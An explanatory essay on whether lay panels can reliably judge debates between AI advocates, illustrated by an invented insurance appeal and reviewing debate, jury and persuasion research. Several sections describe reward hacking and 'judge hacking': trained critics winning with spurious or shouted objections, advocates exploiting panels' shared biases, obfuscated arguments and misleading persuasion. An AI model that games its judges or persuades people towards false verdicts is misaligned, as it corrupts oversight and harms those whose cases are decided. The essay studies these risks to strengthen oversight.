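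The averages also hide a large shared error. After the debate, the majority was right in 83% of the groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 42% of the groups where most had started with the wrong one. Each kind made up half of the groups. An insurer could reduce the risk of a shared error by drawing members from different backgrounds, but only if the mistaken belief is less common in some of them.

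More confident judgments were more often correct. In the combined sample, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all judgments to 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% for those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgments had a confidence of at least 85. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, with higher accuracy. When they kept only judgments with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

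People still overestimated how reliable their most confident judgments were. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, and Rahman and colleagues also found that overconfidence was greatest at the top of the scale. A stricter standard for overturning decisions can still work, but the organisation would have to use test cases to measure how often judgments with a confidence rating of 90 are correct.

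### Discussion after the debate

Discussing the debate did not make judges more accurate in one of the experiments by Carro and colleagues. In it, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then joined an online chat with one to three other judges. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Participants were right 63.0% of the time before the chat and 62.2% afterwards. Six moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

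In another experiment, 105 people chatted with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. The participants' accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their confidence again rose. If discussion makes panel members more confident but no more accurate, an organisation that requires them to be confident before they overturn an AI decision should collect their confidence ratings before they talk to each other.

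These groups differed from a jury in ways that may have limited both the benefits and the harm of discussion. They were small and talked briefly, and nobody had to agree on a verdict, so there was less pressure to join the majority. Everyone had also just read the same debate of about 600 words, so one member was unlikely to have noticed a decisive fact that the others had missed. After a two-day hearing on medical evidence, members would have much more to tell each other.

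### Are these judges accurate enough to overturn an AI decision?

Review reduces errors only if the judges are right more often than the AI on the disputed cases. The table shows how high the AI's error rate on those cases, e, would have to be for each group of judges to help, assuming they treat both sides alike.

| Judges who read a debate | Share right | Review helps if e is above |
|---|---|---|
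| Trained individuals, hidden text (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 12% |
| Individuals, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% |
| Individuals, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 42% |
| Majority of three, unfamiliar science | 63% | 38% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three, unfamiliar science | 65% | 35% |
| Individuals with confidence of at least 85, unfamiliar science | 75% | 25% |

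In the invented insurance case, 30% of the disputed refusals are wrong. Judges as accurate as the trained ones would cut this to 12%, and judges like those in the COVID-19 experiment would leave it at 30%. A panel of three that voted like the groups in the science experiment would raise it to 35–38%.

Suppose instead that the insurer let a single judge overturn a refusal only if the judge's confidence was at least 85. If judges are equally likely to reach that level whichever side is right, they would overturn about six of the 30 wrong refusals in every 100 disputes, and about five of the 70 right ones. The error rate would fall from 30% to 29%. Under this strict standard, the review would no longer be harmful, but it would help very little, because these judges are rarely confident and a quarter of their confident judgments are wrong.

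The results vary widely partly because the tasks differed. The trained judges could rely on verified quotations from a text that settled the question. In the science experiment, judges had only what the advocates told them, and half of the judges began with a mistaken belief. The higher figure is therefore a better guide to disputes that a document can settle, while the lower figures are a better guide to disputes over expert judgement.

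The panel would also face at least two difficulties that these judges didn't. First, the researchers decided which answers the advocates defended, so neither was an AI system's own choice. Real systems are more likely to go wrong where the wrong answer looks plausible, and a panel would probably find such mistakes harder to spot. Second, the judges had no reason to favour either side as "the AI's decision". A panel hearing an appeal would know which side that was, and some members might defer to it.

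### When AI models judge

Researchers often replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters. This is cheaper, but the results are less consistent than with human judges.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem, and a critic either agreed or disagreed with the proposed answer. Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong answers.

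In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true in the other two, where judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Because the two conditions always occurred together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. A medical advocate knows more than the members of a lay panel, so it would probably be better than they are at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the panel might struggle to check its claims.

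Panels of models benefit more from discussion when their members differ. Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to start with right beliefs and others with wrong ones, then let them discuss a debate. The accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn at random from five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

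In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. With three judges, 25.8% of outvoted judges who were right switched, compared with 17.7% of those who were wrong. Panels of different models showed the reverse. This pattern fits what jury research suggests about majorities, although a model that follows instructions to hold a belief isn't much like a person who holds one. The diverse panels also differed in the personalities the researchers had assigned, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference to final accuracy in either kind of panel.

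### Training AI systems with debate

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems, and a judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once a system learns what the judge rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system's scores go up while its answers get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another.

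Researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to track accuracy. When the model trained without an opponent, the judge approved more and more of its solutions, while the share that were correct peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and earned a reward when it convinced the judge that a solution was wrong.

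With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions stayed about the same for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of a fairly small gap. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued, which is more useful because, where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

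The method worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the work that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

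They use a model as the judge because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than people could read in time. They think people should design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging each debate. If developers adopt this approach, human panels would see only a small sample of debates.

### Conditions these experiments leave out

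None of these studies tested a human panel on a long technical dispute. The debates about unfamiliar science were about 600 words long, and those in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were limited to 900. A session on COVID-19 lasted about 11 minutes. A hearing on whether a cancer treatment works might involve several medical trials, a patient's full records and two experts who disagree about statistics. More time would help good advocates explain difficult points, but it would also let bad ones obscure them. The short debates can't show which effect would be stronger.

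The human panels also differed from the one an insurer might use. Their members either voted only on paper, after the researchers had grouped them, or chatted without having to reach a ruling. None of these studies had five people hear a dispute together and decide whether to uphold a decision they knew an AI had made. The studies therefore don't directly measure how much such a panel would defer to the AI, or whether one member could persuade the other four.

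Perhaps most importantly, none of these studies trained advocates to win over human judges. Khan and colleagues came closest. Their system wrote 16 versions of each speech and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result is the best evidence that debate could keep working as advocates improve, but choosing the best of 16 attempts selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training on thousands of verdicts would.

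The models in the early experiments were also bad at arguing for wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it less persuasive when arguing for something false. A system trained to win might not have this weakness, so the early results may understate how hard a lay judge's task would be.

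Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested advocates that followed instructions to be manipulative. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique that didn't make its case any stronger. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI models and didn't backfire, so the effect might have been smaller in an unscreened set.

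Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because there were only four mystery stories, each always used the same order, and two may have been easier than the others. If order does explain it, that would be a serious problem for any hearing, since one side has to speak first. An insurer could test this by presenting the same disputes to different panels in both orders.

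## How AI advocates could exploit lay judges

Most of the advocates in those experiments had never practised on human judges. An insurer that held thousands of hearings could give its AI advocate that practice by rewarding it each time a panel upheld a refusal. Carro and colleagues warn of *judge hacking*, in which an advocate wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

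One useful test for judge hacking is whether the method would work just as well for the side that is wrong. The rhetorical techniques in the detective-story debates count as judge hacking by this test, because they moved verdicts towards whichever side used them. An advocate who shows the panel that a study excluded patients over 70 has persuaded it with a good reason, which is not judge hacking. Judge hacking also differs from lying, because a lie that the panel sees through gains the advocate nothing, and an advocate can hack a judge with true statements alone, for example by dwelling on minor facts until the panel forgets the decisive one.

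Nobody has to intend any of this. The argument that it will happen anyway has four premises:

1. Lay judges make predictable errors.
2. An advocate that earns rewards for verdicts will come to exploit those errors.
3. The opposing advocate can't always repair the damage.
4. Panel members share many of the errors, so a vote doesn't remove them.

If all four are true, a panel that does well in tests with untrained advocates may do badly once the advocates have trained on its verdicts.

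### Errors an advocate could predict

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the reasons why people who supervise AI make systematic errors. Jury research describes more specific weaknesses, and each creates a risk:

| Weakness of lay judges | Risk with an AI advocate | What limits the risk |
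|---|---|---|
| Trust in apparent expertise | It can sound like a specialist on any subject, even when it is wrong | Two copies of the same system sound equally expert |
| Preference for a coherent story | It can try out many arrangements of the evidence and keep the most convincing | The opponent can do the same |
| Weak checking of methods | It can rely on a study whose flaw few lay people would notice | The opponent can point out a simple flaw |
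| Limited attention | It can produce more material than the panel has time to check | The organiser can limit both sides |
| Known opinions of individual members | It can choose arguments to suit them | It needs information about them, and members may want different things |

The sheer volume of text is the risk that human advocates pose least, because writing takes them time. AI judges are vulnerable to it too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether harmless padding made AI judges favour an answer. The bias was 0.55 on the study's scale for a small model and still about 0.13 for stronger ones.

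Tailoring depends on predicting what individual jurors think, which lawyers already pay consultants to do. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, compared three professional jury consultants with two standard statistical methods. Mock jurors recruited online answered questions about their background, experience and attitudes, then read about an employee's claim of wrongful dismissal and chose a verdict. The researchers fitted the statistical models to the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors, and tested them on another 137:

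| Method | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority view of three consultants | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (looks up the most similar jurors) | 79.6% |
| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 81.8% |

The published figures imply that 78 of the 137 jurors chose the more common verdict, so someone who always predicted that verdict would have been right 57% of the time. The consultants improved on this by 12 percentage points and the random forest by 25.

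Neither model was a language model, and the comparison favors them because they were trained on 273 verdicts in the same case. The consultants had seen none. An insurer with hundreds of similar disputes might collect such data, but an advocate in an unusual case couldn't. Knowing which way panel members lean would help an advocate choose which ones to concentrate on, but it wouldn't show how to change their minds.

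Language models may tailor their arguments without such training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models preferred defending positions that suited the judge's assigned persona over positions that matched their own prior beliefs.

These weaknesses may matter on an appeal panel even if they usually affect only close cases and real verdicts mostly follow the evidence. The panel may hear mainly close cases, and a skilled advocate may be able to make a clear case look close.

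### What rewards for verdicts select for

An AI advocate can learn to exploit a panel's weak spots through training, even if nobody is looking for them. Suppose the insurer's advocate has two ways of defending a wrong refusal. It uses the first in 90% of cases, and the panel overturns 90% of those refusals. It uses the second in the other 10%, and the panel overturns only 10% of those. Overall, the panel overturns 82% of wrong refusals.

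Now suppose each round of training makes a kind of argument more common in proportion to how often it wins. After one round, the advocate uses both kinds equally often, and the panel overturns 50% of wrong refusals. The panel overturns 18% after two rounds and 11% after three, even though its members are as careful as before.

If 30% of disputed refusals are wrong and the panel overturns 18% of the correct ones throughout, the error rate after review rises from 18% to 39%, compared with 30% without review. The advocate would probably also get better at defending correct refusals. But even if the panel never overturned another correct refusal, the error rate would be 27%, only three percentage points lower than without review.

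*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are the ones they are least likely to catch. The paper adds that AI systems may make mistakes that people don't make, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for.

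Judge hacking has occurred in experiments with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and others (2026) in which debate training made a model's solutions to mathematics problems more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues' own critic did something similar until they limited the length of its output, and they think hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models that train on their own verdicts and found that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown is not a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct.

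These results may not carry over to people, whose errors differ from those of AI judges. And if a developer trained the advocate against a model that imitates human judges, as Irving and colleagues suggested, the advocate might learn to exploit quirks of that model that people don't share. However, Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others that found training on human feedback can lead models to give convincing but factually flawed answers.

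### How persuasive AI systems are

Evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness, but results varied widely between studies. With other factors held constant, conversations persuaded people more than single messages, and health topics produced larger effects than political ones. A hearing about medical treatment in which the panel can ask questions would have both features.

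Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also measured whether persuasion led people towards the truth. Participants took a quiz while chatting with a persuader who tried to steer them towards either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or an AI model. In the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, participants chose the answer that the persuader wanted this often:

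| Persuader | Steering towards the right answer | Steering towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 85% | 35% |
| AI model | 89% | 46% |

Both the model and the human persuaders did much better when arguing for right answers, partly because participants already knew some of them. The model outperformed people by 11 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers, but by only four when arguing for right ones. This doesn't prove that persuasive skill helps more with wrong answers, because right answers left less room for improvement, but it does show that a persuasive system working alone can do considerable damage.

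Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. The most effective methods worked largely by having the model supply a lot of information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they tended to make its claims less accurate.

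That is roughly what the judge-hacking argument predicts, and it suggests that an insurer's panel should worry more about volume than tailoring. But these models had no opponent to attack their inaccurate claims. The study also measured political attitudes, which have no right answer, so it can't show how often people would have reached a wrong verdict.

Evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes debates in which GPT-4 had personal information about its audience. GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where one of them did better. Those are odds of about 1.8 to 1, smaller than the threefold advantage in the earlier example of unequal advocates. The survey also reports that people generally found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. If both advocates are AI systems,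 that scepticism should affect them equally.

More recent systems appear to be stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found an advantage even over experts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make small models significantly more persuasive, so an insurer might not need the most advanced system to get a very persuasive advocate.

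### When the opponent finds the flaw and still loses

An opponent's correction helps only if the judge uses it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which its strongest AI judge had picked the wrong side. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

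The other 12 debates were about general knowledge. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

Human judges made comparable mistakes in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In 29% of the debates they judged wrongly, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before the honest debater could do much to respond. A panel required to hear both sides out would avoid ending too early, but a dishonest advocate could still appeal to its members' false intuitions.

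In the same analysis, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debates. A stronger honest advocate might have won some of those debates, but a stronger dishonest advocate would also have been harder to beat.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a false case contains an error that neither the judge nor the honest advocate can find in a practical amount of time.

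Suppose the insurer's advocate defends a wrong refusal with a statistical argument in 20 steps, one of which is false. The patient's advocate knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If it has to choose one step for the panel to check, it has a 5% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the panel finds nothing wrong and sides with the insurer. The patient's advocate could insist that one of the steps must be false, but a dishonest advocate could say the same about a sound argument. In the prime-counting game described earlier, Bob could always point to the mistake because he knew the right count for each half.

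*Prover–estimator debate* is a proposed solution. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe how it works:

1. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other system, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks the claim for which it thinks the estimate is most wrong, and breaks that claim down in turn.
4. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a judge to check.

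The prover gains by showing that the estimates are wrong, and the estimator gains by making them accurate. In the example, the estimator can therefore give each of the 20 steps a 95% chance of being true without finding the false one. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it can't systematically pick steps for which 95% is too low, so it gains nothing by hiding the error.

The theory requires the conclusion to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change it much. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps to be true fails this requirement. If the steps are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 36%, but if each has a 99% chance, it is 82%. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence, most of which could be wrong without changing the result, is more likely to be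 stable.

The claim must also break down into pieces that a judge can check, and the estimator must respond to the prover's strategy as well as possible. A 2025 UK AISI plan for showing that a debate-trained system is safe adds a requirement for "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. Judge hacking threatens this requirement, because the protocol may deal with hidden errors but doesn't help if the panel misjudges the simple claim at the end. UK AISI acknowledges that its plan can't yet support a strong argument that a system is safe.

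Guan and Hou tested the protocol by training two copies of a small language model on questions about long texts, with a more capable model checking the final claims. The debates didn't produce truthful reasoning. The copies either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame not only the model's size but also a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach. The result is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the debating model had only one billion parameters and, before training, sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

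### Errors the whole panel shares

A majority vote protects a panel from errors that only a few members make. Suppose one argument misleads 40% of people and another misleads 70%. These are also their win rates against a single judge. Against a panel of five, the first wins 32% of the time and the second 84%. An advocate that trains on panel verdicts therefore has even more reason to look for errors that most people share.

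AI judges provide an extreme example. In panels made up of a single model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated how strongly the members' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The estimates on one set of tasks were 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

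n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.70, five judges are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and with 0.95 they are worth barely more than one. Panels that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

People drawn at random differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a human panel. This variety is one reason to think juries could be part of the solution. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for urgent work on judge hacking, warning that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, but that a majority vote preserves any bias most members share.

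Open questions include how to use panel members' confidence, how to make panels diverse, whether members should talk to each other, and whether to combine people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues' experiments give early answers, but the researchers wrote the statements that their debaters defended. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how a jury performs in the worst case, when an adversary can choose from all the false claims it could make. A jury might do well on average and still fail on the few claims that a trained advocate would choose.

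### Protocols that tolerate human error

Another approach accepts that judges will make systematic errors and tries to limit the damage. In a 2025 proposal for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving assume that people answer at most a small fraction, ε, of simple questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a rule, R, that marks some questions as unreliable, and he may replace the human answer to any marked question with his own. The limit is

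Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

where x is a question drawn at random from some agreed set, and R(x) = 1 means that Bob has marked it. In theory, if both sides have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 questions and ε is 2%, so Bob may replace 20 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob can replace it and win. If 60 separate answers support her case and any 35 would be enough, he can't defeat it. An advocate could therefore no longer win with a case that depends on one question people reliably get wrong.

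A full list of Bob's choices would be far too long to write down. The proposal is therefore to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it, starting fresh each time, whether to reject a given answer. Sampling questions at random would show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

It is also unclear which questions to use when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about only 2% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that mostly fall within that 2%. Measuring errors on the questions debaters raise would avoid this problem, but those questions change as the debaters learn.

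A reader who commented on the proposal objected that the questions that matter to any one dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could replace the answers to all of them and stay within the limit. Alice would then lose even when she was right. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that teams with more time and expertise could check some of them. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which its author admitted "isn't amazing".

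### What the honest side can do with the same skill

Optimists about debate point out that the honest advocate can be just as skilled as the dishonest one and has a real flaw to identify. Several results support them. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and in the quiz experiment, both people and AI were far more successful when steering participants towards the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models persuaded better when they argued for what they already believed, which favours the truth if those beliefs are mostly correct. But in the same study's direct comparisons, arguments against a model's beliefs earned higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance.

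Debate may also protect weak judges. When Kenton and colleagues replaced their AI judge with an even weaker one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, but an extra round of debate offset this. When they instructed the model to misbehave, training still made its answers more accurate, and the improvement was larger with debate than without it.

The honest advocate can also tell the panel that the other side is manipulating it, which works best when the panel can check the accusation. If the patient's advocate says that none of the insurer's 40 facts concerns patients over 70, the panel can go through the list. A general warning is much less useful, because a dishonest advocate can give the same one.

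If only the dishonest advocate is willing to manipulate the panel, it also gains the same kind of advantage as the better advocate in the earlier example. Rewarding both advocates for winning would tend to reduce that advantage, but it would also train the advocate defending the truth to manipulate people.

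## Procedures that make a panel more reliable

A skilled advocate can always look for a panel's weaknesses, but the insurer can decide who sits on the panel, what members learn beforehand, how the hearing runs and how many votes it takes to overturn a refusal. Researchers have tested several of these choices on mock juries and a few in real trials. They usually measured what jurors understood or how they voted, and rarely whether verdicts became more accurate.

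### Choosing the members

Lawyers already screen jurors in scientific cases. Hans describes the questionnaire from one of the Roundup trials, which asked whether jurors or people close to them had training in fields such as statistics, epidemiology and toxicology. It didn't ask how much they trusted science, although jurors who worried about science understood less in the Delaware experiment. An insurer could ask potential panel members about both their training and their trust in science.

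A more drastic option is to seat only people with relevant education. English and American courts used such "special juries" for many years, until lawmakers came to prefer juries that represent the whole community. Hans and Saks advise against bringing them back, because educated members keep their biases, one expert may dominate the rest, and the jury becomes less diverse. In two mock-jury studies by Bergold and Kovera, members of diverse juries more often made high-quality contributions to the discussion, though this doesn't show that their verdicts were better.

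The insurer could also screen candidates by having them decide old disputes whose answers it knows. The bail judges who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, so a CV may be a poor guide to who will do well.

### Tutorials and videos

A neutral tutorial gives members the background before the advocates start to argue about it. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2009), in *Improving Jury Understanding and Use of DNA Expert Evidence*, showed 470 Australians an online murder trial. In six of the seven versions, a DNA expert gave an 18-minute tutorial that began with simple facts and built up to harder ones. In the seventh, jurors learned only that the DNA tests were inconclusive. Everyone had answered 19 questions about DNA a week or two earlier, and they answered them again after the trial, along with ten new ones. The share of correct answers was as follows:

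| | Before the trial | After the trial | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tutorial | 24% | 61% | 66% |
| Without a DNA expert | 22% | 38% | 48% |

The group without an expert also improved, perhaps because some members looked up the answers, so the testimony accounts for about 21 points of the 37-point gain. Every expert gave the tutorial, so the experiment can't show that the tutorial teaches more than ordinary expert testimony would.

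Jurors judged their own understanding poorly. Those who found the testimony easier to follow had learned slightly less, and jurors' confidence in the verdict was unrelated to how much they knew. An insurer should therefore test its panel members after a tutorial instead of asking whether they understood it.

Pictures and animations improved learning only slightly, if at all, but they may have affected verdicts. Among jurors who scored low on the final test, 75% convicted after a purely spoken presentation and 55% after one with visual aids throughout. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson regard the lower rate as an improvement because the other evidence was weak, but the case had no known correct verdict.

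A tutorial can also warn jurors about specific faults. LaBat and colleagues made a video that explains how examiners compare prints and what they may properly claim in court. It runs about four and a half minutes, according to FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*. In the first test, people who had watched the video gave lower ratings to improper testimony. But all the testimony in that test was improper, so the video might have made them suspicious of experts in general.

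The second test, *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023), measured whether the video helped jurors distinguish good testimony from bad. The researchers showed 641 people a mock trial, and most versions included either good or bad testimony about a print. Without the video, jurors rated the two kinds of testimony about equally. With it, they rated the expert who gave bad testimony about half a standard deviation less credible than the one who gave good testimony. The researchers also tried special instructions after the trial, which had no effect.

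Verdicts, however, stayed the same. Jurors may have recognised the bad testimony and then convicted or acquitted for other reasons. A tutorial could therefore make the insurer's panel members better at criticising evidence without changing r or f.

A tutorial can cover only the faults its makers thought of, and an advocate that trains on verdicts would learn to exploit others. The tutorial's makers may also favour one side. Hans reports that some patent lawyers objected to a video introducing jurors to the patent system because they thought it favoured the patent office's view. A small study found, however, that the video greatly increased knowledge.

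### A neutral expert

The panel could also hear from a doctor neither side has hired. In the early 1990s, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, interviewed judges who had appointed their own experts. Of the 58 judges who said whether the outcome had matched the expert's advice, only two said it hadn't, and both had decided the case without a jury. Two other experts had only explained the technical issues, without giving advice.

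In most of a dozen jury cases, too, these experts' testimony appeared to dominate. In one, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who said their working conditions had harmed them. The jury followed the doctor's findings for every worker, sometimes in the worker's favour and sometimes in the employer's.

This doesn't prove that the experts decided the outcomes. Many judges said the expert's opinion was only one factor, and a good expert will often agree with a verdict that the other evidence supports. Following an expert who is right isn't bad, but a panel that *always* follows the expert has the same r and f as the expert, so the insurer might as well let the expert decide.

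Experimental results are less consistent. *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (Cooper and Hall, 2000) found that jurors sided with the court's expert except when the expert favoured a corporate defendant. If the insurer's panel behaved the same way, it would follow advice to overturn a refusal and resist advice to uphold one, which would raise both r and f. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko and colleagues, 1991), 686 registered voters who were shown a rape trial gave neutral experts no more weight than the parties' experts. Jurors who deliberated responded less to what the neutral experts said, so they may also have paid less attention to it.

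An alternative is a blinded expert, who reviews the case for one side without knowing which side is paying. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested this with 275 people who watched a staged malpractice trial. A blinded expert doubled or halved the odds of a verdict for the patient, depending on which side the expert supported. Without one, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent, so doubling or halving the odds gives about 63% or 30%. Blinding may make experts more honest, but it also makes them more persuasive when they are wrong. The researchers had written the case so that the doctor was negligent, and a blinded expert on the doctor's side led jurors away from that answer.

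Some judges try to limit a court-appointed expert's influence by telling jurors to give the expert no extra weight, or by hiding who made the appointment. A safer approach for the insurance panel would be to limit which questions the doctor answers. For example, the doctor could say whether the medical trials included patients like this one, but not whether the refusal should stand.

### Equal time and equal access to records

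If both advocates have the same files, the insurer's advocate cannot gain an advantage by searching more patient records. But the patient's advocate also needs to understand the files, which is a reason to use two copies of the same AI system.

Equal time doesn't always give both sides an equal chance, because it can take longer to refute a claim than to make one. If each side has ten minutes, an advocate could make 20 claims and leave its opponent 30 seconds to answer each. The organiser could also limit how many claims each side makes, much as Kenton and colleagues limited the length of their AI critic's objections.

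The order of the hearing also affects how easily members can compare the two sides. Hans cites Diamond's proposal to hear opposing experts one after the other, because in an ordinary trial they may testify days or weeks apart. For the insurance panel, both advocates could discuss one study before either moves on to the next.

### Narrow questions

Panel members are more likely to look up the answer to a specific question, such as "Did the main study include anyone over 70?", than to a broad one like "Was the refusal right?", which they can answer from their overall impression. In American civil courts, a jury that returns a *special verdict* answers a list of factual questions, and the judge works out from the answers who has won.

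Asking jurors narrow questions instead of asking only who should win can change the result. In the first experiment in *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), 267 people read about a maid who sued her former employer for telling another employer that he suspected her of theft. Some decided only who should win. Others had to decide whether the statement was defamatory, whether it had injured her, whether the employer had acted with malice or recklessness, and whether he had proved it true. She could win only if all four answers favored her. Only 49% of this group found malice or recklessness, so at most 49% could have decided for her, compared with 66% of all participants. Asking jurors to give reasons for an ordinary verdict made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 49 juries heard a longer version of the case and deliberated. Those given narrow questions, who also had to give reasons,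 again found for her less often.

Wiggins and Breckler got a different result in 1990 with a version of the same case. The narrow questions didn't change who won, but they led to higher damages. In one experiment on criminal cases, Sood found that step-by-step questions increased acquittals without improving jurors' understanding of the law.

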